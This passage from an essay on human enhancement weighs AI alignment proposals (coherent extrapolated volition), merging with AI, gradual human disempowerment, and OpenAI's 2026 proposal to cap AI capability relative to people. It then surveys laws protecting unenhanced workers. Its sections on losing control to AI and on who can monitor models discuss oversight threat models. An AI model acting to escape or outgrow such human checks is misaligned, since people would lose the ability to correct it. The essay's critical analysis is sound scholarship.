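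The evidence on dependence covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

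Skills can fade too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. Doctors were not assigned to AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

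*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays roughly as good as those of students helped by a human expert. But they did less to plan and monitor their own work, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". The paper also cites studies in which AI brought small to medium gains in higher-order thinking by giving feedback over several rounds and offering alternatives to compare. This fits Erler and Müller's view that the effect depends on how the adviser works. A company that designs an AI adviser can therefore largely decide whether its customers keep the skills they need to question its advice.

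### Which humans AI should follow

An AI system that affects a whole society can't just follow one user. Hanna and Ruth are both human and want different things, so the common reply that it should follow human values doesn't settle what it should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together".

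"Extrapolated" means working out those improved wishes from the ones people have now. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B gets him what he really wants. "Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes broadly agree. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive, partly so that groups would have no reason to fight over whose values went into the first powerful AI.

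Correcting a mistake about a box doesn't change what the man wants, but making Ruth think faster and know more might change what she wants, because enhancement provides that same speed and knowledge. Suppose an AI has to decide whether museums should keep their printed labels, which Ruth needs. If the AI asks what Ruth would want with Hanna's memory, that imagined Ruth has no use for labels and might prefer another expedition. The AI would then remove the labels on the grounds that Ruth herself would want this.

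The philosopher Peter Railton suggested a way round this in the 1980s. On his account, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want for the person they actually are. An imagined Ruth with perfect recall would know that the real Ruth can't find specimens without labels, and would tell the AI to keep the labels. This is a considerable improvement, but it still depends on the imagined Ruth caring enough about the real one's pleasures. She might think it kindest to recommend the implant.

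Yudkowsky's full formula gives Ruth some further protection. It covers what we would want if we were more the people we wish we were, and Ruth doesn't wish to be someone who finds odd specimens boring. The AI is also meant to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. If the extrapolated wishes of enhanced and unenhanced people diverged, the AI shouldn't impose either. But doing nothing could also favour the enhanced, if museums were already dropping their labels.

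Enhanced people would have another advantage. Nobody knows how to compute a coherent extrapolated volition, so anyone who tried would need evidence of what wiser people want. Hanna could offer her own opinions as evidence, since she already knows more and thinks faster, while Ruth's would look like the kind of opinions that extrapolation is supposed to improve on. But Hanna's implant has been shown to improve only her memory for plants, so anyone who accepted her argument would have to assume that it had also improved her judgement about how to live.

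Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with others that privilege one set of values. They note that somebody must first decide which values to privilege, and that a person may never be able to reach the state of mind they aspire to. If Ruth never reached hers, she would be living by the wishes of someone she never became.

### Whether merging would keep people relevant

If AI systems become far more capable than people, nobody may be able to check whether those systems are following anyone's values. Musk and Altman hope that merging with AI would solve this, because an AI that was part of us couldn't leave us behind or compete with us. Clark and Chalmers's view lends that hope some support, since it implies that a person could remain one thinker while most of the thinking happened in a machine.

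Critics doubt that the human part of an AI-integrated person would stay in charge. For some years after a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner had almost nothing to add, and overruling the program usually made the move worse.

Suppose a merged person's brain and AI each do half of the thinking at first, and the amount the AI does doubles every year while the amount the brain does stays the same. The brain does about 3% of the thinking after five years and about 0.1% after ten. A defender of merging can answer that doing the work isn't the same as controlling it, since a driver supplies almost none of a car's power but still decides where it goes.

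That reply holds as long as the human part can tell whether it is getting what it wants. A driver can check by looking out of the window, but Hanna can check her AI's results only if she understands them well enough to judge them and the AI hasn't changed the values she judges by. Competition would also discourage checking, because a merged botanist who accepts every AI decision will finish more work than one who reviews them all, at least until something goes badly wrong.

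Other critics object to the bargain itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they may have made a mistake earlier. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who replaced enough of their brain with chips might not survive, and would leave behind a different being, possibly one without consciousness. Schneider's objection applies to a radical merger but not to Hanna's desk system, which leaves her brain in place.

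Merging also offers nothing to people who decline it. Even if it worked perfectly, only merged people would stay relevant, and Ruth would have to rely on their goodwill instead of the AI's.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Enhanced people might lose their influence as well. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled or seized power. They reason that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

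AI could replace people in most of these roles. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it, because the AI was cheaper or better. But a government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, much as some governments that depend on oil revenue neglect theirs. Losses in one area would also weaken people's position in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and people could come to see all this as normal through AI-made culture.

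One objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think such formal powers may not be enough. Shareholders who can't understand what a company does have little real control over it, and a right to vote is worth less if people rely on AI systems to tell them what they are voting on. A better objection is that AI systems that really served their users could warn them and help them organise. This might work if people acted early, but a company or country that refused to use AI while its rivals used it would fall behind, so a warning alone wouldn't remove the pressure to use it.

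The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and nobody has shown how fast the process would go or that it would be irreversible. But the early stages of the process would look much like the loss of the herbarium's labels, which excluded Ruth without anyone intending it. If AI systems later ran the herbarium and stopped explaining their classifications in terms that any botanist could follow, Hanna would be excluded in the same way. Enhancement may therefore delay some people's loss of influence without preventing it, and the delay could give them less reason to object while Ruth's position worsened.

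### A limit that rises with human ability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to set such a limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned.

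An OpenAI post proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can be, and that they be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

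That is a little harsh, since a company that agreed to any definite limit would have accepted a real constraint. But a limit relative to people means little until someone specifies which people. Suppose AI may be at most twice as capable as the average person, and everyone scores 100, so the limit is 200. Half the population then enhances and scores 300, which raises the average to 200 and the limit to 400. The strongest permitted AI is now only a third more capable than Hanna, who enhanced. For Ruth, who didn't, it has gone from twice as capable as her to four times, though she did nothing to allow the change.

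If the limit followed unenhanced people instead, it would stay at 200. Ruth would be no further behind AI than before, but enhanced people would be more capable than any AI they could legally build. They would have a strong reason to object, especially if better AI could cure diseases that they and Ruth both feared.

AI assistance makes the choice of baseline even more important. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that an OpenAI policy document from April described superintelligence as able to outperform the smartest humans even when they use AI. If people's abilities include what they can do with AI, the limit could rise as AI improves. Suppose a person with an assistant performs at 60% of the assistant's own level, and the limit is twice the person's performance. Each generation of AI could then be 20% more capable than the last, indefinitely,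 even if people's own abilities stayed the same. People also differ greatly in how much AI they use. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user.

OpenAI's proposal to measure progress partly by perplexity doesn't solve this problem. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Perplexity can help rank models, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. It is a poor way to compare models with people, who are already much worse than language models at predicting text but still do many other things well.

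OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This test comes closer to what matters, but its result also depends on who does the monitoring. If a few enhanced inspectors could follow a model's reasoning, the model might pass even though nobody else could check the model or the inspectors. Ruth would then have to trust people whose values she may no longer share to tell her whether the AI was under control.

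## What societies can do to protect unenhanced people

A seed company is hiring a botanist and prefers applicants with an implant linked to an AI system. Hanna now has one, but Ruth doesn't, and the company turns Ruth down without an interview. To help Ruth, a government could ban the implant, set up separate contests for unenhanced people, protect her right to refuse, forbid the company from preferring applicants with implants, or offer her an implant or an income. Versions of all these measures already exist, though most of their designers were trying to solve other problems.

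### Banning the technology

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) drafts a treaty called the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that had a deliberate, inheritable genetic change. Members couldn't opt out of particular articles. The ban makes no exception for treatment, so parents couldn't use editing to spare a child a fatal disease.

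Annas and his co-authors thought the danger to mothers and children was enough to justify the treaty, but they also cited the risk to unenhanced people. A new species or subspecies might regard ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans who feared this might kill the newcomers first. Because the decision would affect everyone, they wanted a body representing the whole world to make it. A ban in the meantime would put the burden of proof on people who wanted to go ahead.

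Such treaties are hard to pass. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone talks on a narrower treaty against human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Almost no government supported cloning babies, but governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

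The closest treaty in force is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European agreement on medicine and human rights. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim isn't to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore rules out genetic enhancement even when children couldn't inherit the change, unlike the treaty that Annas and his co-authors drafted. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counted 29 of these, among more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations restrict inheritable editing. The 29 did not include Britain, Germany, China or the United States.

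When He Jiankui edited embryos in China, he broke ethical guidelines that had no legal force. A court later sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. His case shows that a voluntary rule won't stop a determined scientist, but it is weak evidence of how well a criminal law would work.

Commercial interest has grown since. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on inheritable editing. Later that year Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to use for preventing disease. Since 2015 the US Congress has used yearly budget laws to stop the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos, but a company could look for a country that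 allows them. Annas and colleagues cite a prediction by Gregory Stock, who favours inheritable editing, that every country would have an economic reason to break a treaty and capture the market.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) opposes broad bans on enhancement even if governments could enforce them. He argues that every society contains groups that could overpower others. The tallest 90% of people could in principle enslave the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. Bostrom also doubts that humanity would split into enhanced and unenhanced camps. People would more likely have many different enhancements in different degrees, and their abilities would overlap with those of unenhanced people.

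Bostrom thinks a liberal state should normally restrict enhancement only when somebody uses it to harm others, and should otherwise rely on education, persuasion and social reform. But he thinks anyone planning to create a being powerful enough to take over the planet would first have to make sure that it had humane inclinations.

Height is a reassuring example because tall people don't think of themselves as a group, but majorities that do have sometimes enslaved minorities with the law's help. Still, Bostrom is right that the fear of a war between species is a poor reason to forbid a treatment for inherited disease. His reply helps Ruth less. He grants that discrimination could become serious and recommends a climate of tolerance, but the seed company may be perfectly tolerant and simply expect Hanna to do more work.

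Neither the proposed treaty nor Article 13 would affect the company, because the implant it prefers doesn't change anyone's genes. A national law could ban AI-linked implants for healthy people, and Hanna would have to give hers up. But the law would need an exception for patients such as Casey Harrell, who talks through his implant, and the company could still prefer applicants who had one for medical reasons. It could also photograph its plants and send the pictures to enhanced botanists abroad. Ruth would then lose the work even though Hanna had given up her implant.

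### Separate competitions

Sports authorities have tried for decades to protect unenhanced competitors by excluding enhanced ones. Anti-doping rules restrict only people who want to compete, so they are much milder than a general ban. But they miss many athletes who dope. The psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 athletes anonymously at two international competitions in 2011, and estimated that 44% at one and 57% at the other had doped in the previous year, far more than tests caught. Still, athletes who have to hide their doping can't take whatever they like, so clean athletes are probably better off with the rules than without them.

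On 24 May 2026 a company held the first Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, where athletes were allowed to take banned substances. *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reports the organisers' figure that 38 of the 42 athletes had taken such substances under medical supervision for eight weeks. Winners got $250,000, with $1 million more for beating a world record. The table gives some of the results listed in *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026), with times in seconds.

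| Event | Winner | Said they were clean | Winning time | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 50 m freestyle | Kristian Gkolomeev | No | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Men's 50 m butterfly | Ben Proud | No | 22.32 | 22.27 |
| Men's 50 m backstroke | Hunter Armstrong | Yes | 24.21 | 23.55 |
| Men's 100 m sprint | Fred Kerley | Yes | 9.97 | 9.58 |
| Women's 100 m sprint | Tristan Evelyn | Yes | 11.25 | 10.49 |

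Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) points out that Gkolomeev set the only record in 22 events. He had already swum about as fast in a demonstration. He also wore a synthetic suit banned at the Olympics, so nobody can tell how much of his 0.07-second margin came from drugs.

If the organisers' figure and the athletes' statements are both true, three of the four people who took no drugs won their events. This isn't good evidence that the drugs don't work, because the field was small and uneven, and Kerley is a former world champion. Comparing athletes with their own earlier performances would be a fairer test. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) counts 13 personal bests, though swimsuits could explain some of those in the pool.

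The swimming federation, World Aquatics, called the Enhanced Games a "circus, built on short-cuts". Frodyma (2026) reports in *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games* that Titmus, an Australian swimmer, joked that the athletes might as well "put fins on". But Hunter Armstrong told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*, that eight members of the US national team had asked how to enter the next one. The parent company also sells many of the same substances to the public, so the Games advertise enhancement to people who will never race.

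World Aquatics had tried to keep its swimmers away from the Enhanced Games. Fox Mandal's *Enhanced Games Lawsuit Against Sports Bodies Dismissed* describes By-Law 10, which makes anyone who takes part in or supports such an event ineligible for the federation's own competitions and posts. The rule could exclude Armstrong even though he says he raced clean, so it protects the unenhanced category partly by restricting unenhanced people. The organisers sued for $800 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025, and *No Monopoly in the Pool* (Geng, 2026) reports that they missed the deadline to try again. They apparently didn't need to, since they were already succeeding in signing swimmers, according to a person familiar with the case quoted by the Associated Press.

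Sport can separate enhanced and unenhanced people because a race has no purpose apart from its rules. Swimmers only need to reach the other end of the pool because the race requires it, so a faster time with fins isn't a better result in the same event. Max Martin, who runs the Enhanced Games, agreed that official record books should leave out results achieved under "a different set of rules". Sport can also enforce the separation, because swimmers depend on one federation for most of the contests that matter, and it can test everyone who enters.

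The seed company, by contrast, needs to know what its plants are. A correct identification is worth the same to its customers whoever makes it. Suppose the company has ten posts, and an enhanced botanist identifies 40 plants an hour while an unenhanced one identifies 10. If a law reserved four posts for unenhanced people, output would fall from 400 plants an hour to 280, and a competitor in a country without the law could undercut the company. An anti-doping rule causes spectators no comparable loss, because they don't use what the swimmers produce.

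Some work is more like sport, in that people may value an unenhanced person's performance even when others can do better. People still watch human chess players although computers play far better, and visitors might pay for a walk with a botanist who can be surprised by a plant. A certificate could assure customers that an unenhanced person had done the work, as a label does for handmade goods. If enough people cared, Ruth might be able to make a living this way. But inspectors would have trouble enforcing the certificate, since a blood test can't show whether someone consulted an AI system at home.

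### A right to refuse

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers headbands as well as implants. According to a brochure from the British, Canadian and German commissions for UNESCO, the Recommendation "prohibits any implicit and explicit coercion to use neurotechnology". Employers should consult workers first, keep any use "strictly voluntary" and let workers stop at any time. Policies on enhancement should not "exacerbate social inequalities, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity". Healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance.

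Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that states should prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" to use neurotechnology for enhancement. The seed company's preference could well count as indirect pressure, because Ruth can improve her chances only by having surgery. But UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) calls UNESCO's Recommendation "non-binding guidance", so it would help Ruth only if her country passed a law based on it.

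China's official guidelines address her problem more directly. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) call for strict regulation of BCIs in employment, education and other competitive areas, to "ensure fairness in social competition". They also call for fair treatment of both the people a device is meant for and everyone else, which implies that people without a BCI might need protection too.

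The guidelines accept enhancement within limits. They recommend that research concentrate on restoring lost functions, but devices to regulate attention, sleep or memory may go ahead "to a certain extent" under strict regulation and with a clear benefit. The part on enhancement research assumes that the devices are non-invasive, so it doesn't deal with an implant like Hanna's. It also advises against replacing human decisions with a device until the device has proved better than people and society agrees, which offers little reassurance to someone who expects both to happen.

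These guidelines aren't binding either. *Ethical Innovation in Neurotechnology* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports that another Chinese guideline, for medical research on neurotechnology, also stresses limiting non-medical enhancement. *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries*, a government plan translated by CSET, shows that China is promoting its BCI industry and aims to reach the top of world rankings. The plan needn't conflict with the guidelines, but officials working with both may find it easier to count companies than to measure whether competition is fair.

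Some American states have binding laws about a simpler device, an implanted chip the size of a grain of rice that employers could use to identify workers. In 2017 a Wisconsin company, Three Square Market, offered its staff these chips so that they could open doors and buy snacks. Washington's law, which took effect on 11 June 2026, bars employers from requiring, asking or coercing anyone to have one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington State Legislature's text of the law covers job applicants as well as employees and lets courts award them damages.

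Davis Wright Tremaine counts 13 other states with laws against compulsory chips, while LexisNexis (2026) counts at least 11. Nevada also restricts voluntary implants. Brianna Thomas, who sponsored Washington's law, told GeekWire (*Microchipped at work*) that employers have too much power over workers for consent to mean much. Few companies were using the chips, so it is hard to show that the laws have changed anyone's behaviour. But passing them early had an advantage. Washington's senate approved the bill unanimously, which would have been less likely if thousands of voters had already had chips they liked.

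It isn't clear whether these laws would cover an AI-linked implant. A similar bill before the Minnesota Legislature defines a microchip as a device under the skin that contains an identification number and personal information which an external scanner can read. A brain implant could fit that definition, but a court might read it narrowly because lawmakers were thinking of identity tags. Washington exempts devices used solely for medical purposes, so an implant that treated memory loss and also helped its owner at work might not qualify.

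Even if the law covered the implant, the seed company could reply that it had never asked Ruth to get one and had only preferred someone who already had one. A right to refuse would protect Ruth from being forced to have surgery, but not from competing for the job with Hanna, whose implant puts Ruth at a serious disadvantage.

### Discrimination and accommodation

A law could instead forbid employers to take an implant into account. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 similarly bars employers with at least 15 workers from using genetic information when they hire, fire or promote people, and generally from asking for it. Courts have applied it even to tests with no medical purpose. A company in Georgia asked two warehouse workers for cheek swabs to find out who had been leaving faeces in the building, and in 2015 a jury awarded the workers $2.2 million.

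If people with edited genes ever apply for jobs, the Act would probably stop an employer from testing applicants' DNA and rejecting those without edits. It would also protect applicants with edits from an employer who distrusted them. The Act doesn't cover implants, but lawmakers have begun to copy it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2994* (2026) would stop employers in the state from requesting or using data from neurotechnology in most employment decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that employers who broke the rules could be sued. The bill was in committee in February 2026.

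Secrecy works better for genetic disease than it would for enhancement. Someone who carries a gene for an illness wants to hide it, so a ban on employers asking helps her, but Hanna wants the company to know about her implant. If everyone with an implant mentions it, the company can guess that an applicant who doesn't mention one hasn't got one. So the law would have to forbid the company to use the information even when applicants volunteered it, and it is difficult to prove why a company chose one botanist over another.

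Disability law offers Ruth more protection, because it can require an employer to change the job. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled person who can do the essential tasks, unless this would cause undue hardship. It defines a disability as a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major activity, such as learning or concentrating. The regulations judge whether a limitation is substantial by comparing the person with most people in the general population. So if nearly everyone had Hanna's memory, Ruth's ordinary one might count as substantially limited.

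But Ruth would also need an impairment, which roughly means a disorder, and the law doesn't count ordinary traits such as average height. The test therefore compares her with both the current population and what is normal for the species. She could fall far behind the current population and still not qualify, because her memory was normal for the species. Legislators could change the definition or list unenhanced people as a separate protected group. Ruth might prefer the second option, because under the first her lawyers would have to argue that a normal human memory is an impairment. But many Deaf people use disability law while denying that deafness is a defect, and she could take the same position about her memory.

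Disability law can also protect people who refuse a treatment. A deaf applicant who declines a cochlear implant is still legally disabled, and an employer can't reject her for declining it if she can do the job with reasonable adjustments.

American law protects some people who refuse a technology for religious reasons. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, believed the hand scanner his employer used to record working hours was connected with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company let workers with injured hands type in a number instead, but wouldn't let him. He retired, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict worth more than half a million dollars against the company. Ruth has no religious objection to an implant, so she couldn't bring the same claim. A legislature could extend this protection to anyone with a sincere objection, but employers would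 then have to deal with many more requests.

If the job at the seed company requires an AI system, the obvious adjustment is to let Ruth read its answers on a screen and type her questions. In the earlier comparison, an implant saved a healthy typist very little time, so a company would struggle to show that the job needed one. A duty to justify such preferences could therefore protect people well against employers who were merely impressed by new technology.

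The duty would protect Ruth less as implants improved. The table assumes that laws against requiring or preferring implants cover this device and that disability law, or a similar law, covers Ruth.

| What the company does | Law against requiring or requesting implants | Law against preferring implants | Duty to make adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands an implant | Breaks the law | Breaks the law | Must offer Ruth a screen if she can do the job with one |
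| Prefers an implant | May break the law | Breaks the law | Must offer Ruth a screen if she can do the job with one |
| Demands 300 identifications a day | Complies | Complies | Must offer Ruth a screen, but can reject her if she still can't reach 300 |

The last rule doesn't mention implants. US law sometimes lets people challenge a requirement that disproportionately excludes a protected group, and the employer then has to show that the job needs it. That would help Ruth if the company had picked 300 because only people with implants could reach it, but she would lose if the company really has 300 plants a day to identify.

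Anti-discrimination laws are easiest to defend when an employer judges people by something irrelevant to their work. Hanna's implant is relevant because it raises her output, so a law that made the company ignore that difference would in effect reserve a job for Ruth. The EU-funded project TechEthos (2023) recommends "appropriate and proportionate regulation" of enhancement to protect equality and prevent discrimination. Whether a regulation was proportionate would depend on how much output a society was willing to give up, and a small firm could bear a smaller loss than a museum with a public grant.

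### Paying for implants or for people

Some of Ruth's colleagues may want the implant but be unable to pay for it. A government could buy it for them, as many do with cochlear implants. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but nobody else would be restricted. Annas and his co-authors dismissed equal access to genetic improvement as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their estimate, fewer than one person in ten could get modern medical care. Their objection is stronger for the world as a whole than for a rich country with public health insurance.

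Subsidizing enhancements can make things worse for people who refuse them. Suppose 100 botanists compete for 50 jobs, and employers hire people with implants first. Thirty botanists have implants, 40 want one but can't afford it, and 30 don't want one. The 30 with implants get jobs, and the other 70 compete for the remaining 20, so each has about a 29% chance. If a subsidy then lets the 40 get implants, 70 botanists have implants and take all 50 jobs. The 30 who refuse now have no chance, although the policy has made access to implants more equal.

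The government could instead support those 30 by paying everyone on a low income. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked a little over an hour less per week on average, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs. So a guaranteed income needn't make people give up work, but there is no reason to expect it to get Ruth back to identifying plants. The experiment also lasted only three years, and she would need support for the rest of her life.

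A tax on the seed company's extra profits could help fund Ruth's income. The company could then keep its preference, Hanna could keep her job and her implant, and Ruth could keep her memory as it is and still have a decent living. Of all the measures, this interferes least with people's choices, but it gives Ruth no say in how the company or any other workplace runs. Someone who wanted the curatorship for its salary might accept this arrangement, but not someone who wanted to work with the plants.

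Payments to unenhanced people cost each enhanced person less when fewer people need them. Suppose every unenhanced person needs 20,000 a year and enhanced people share the bill equally. If half the population is unenhanced, each enhanced person pays 20,000. If a tenth is, each pays about 2,200, and if only one person in a hundred is, each pays about 200. Labels and other adjustments, by contrast, cost more per unenhanced person as the number of unenhanced people falls. A society might therefore rely on adjustments while many people are unenhanced and move towards payments as their number falls.

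By then, unenhanced people would have few votes to defend the payments. They could try to write a guarantee into the constitution while they were still a majority, but a later majority could amend it.
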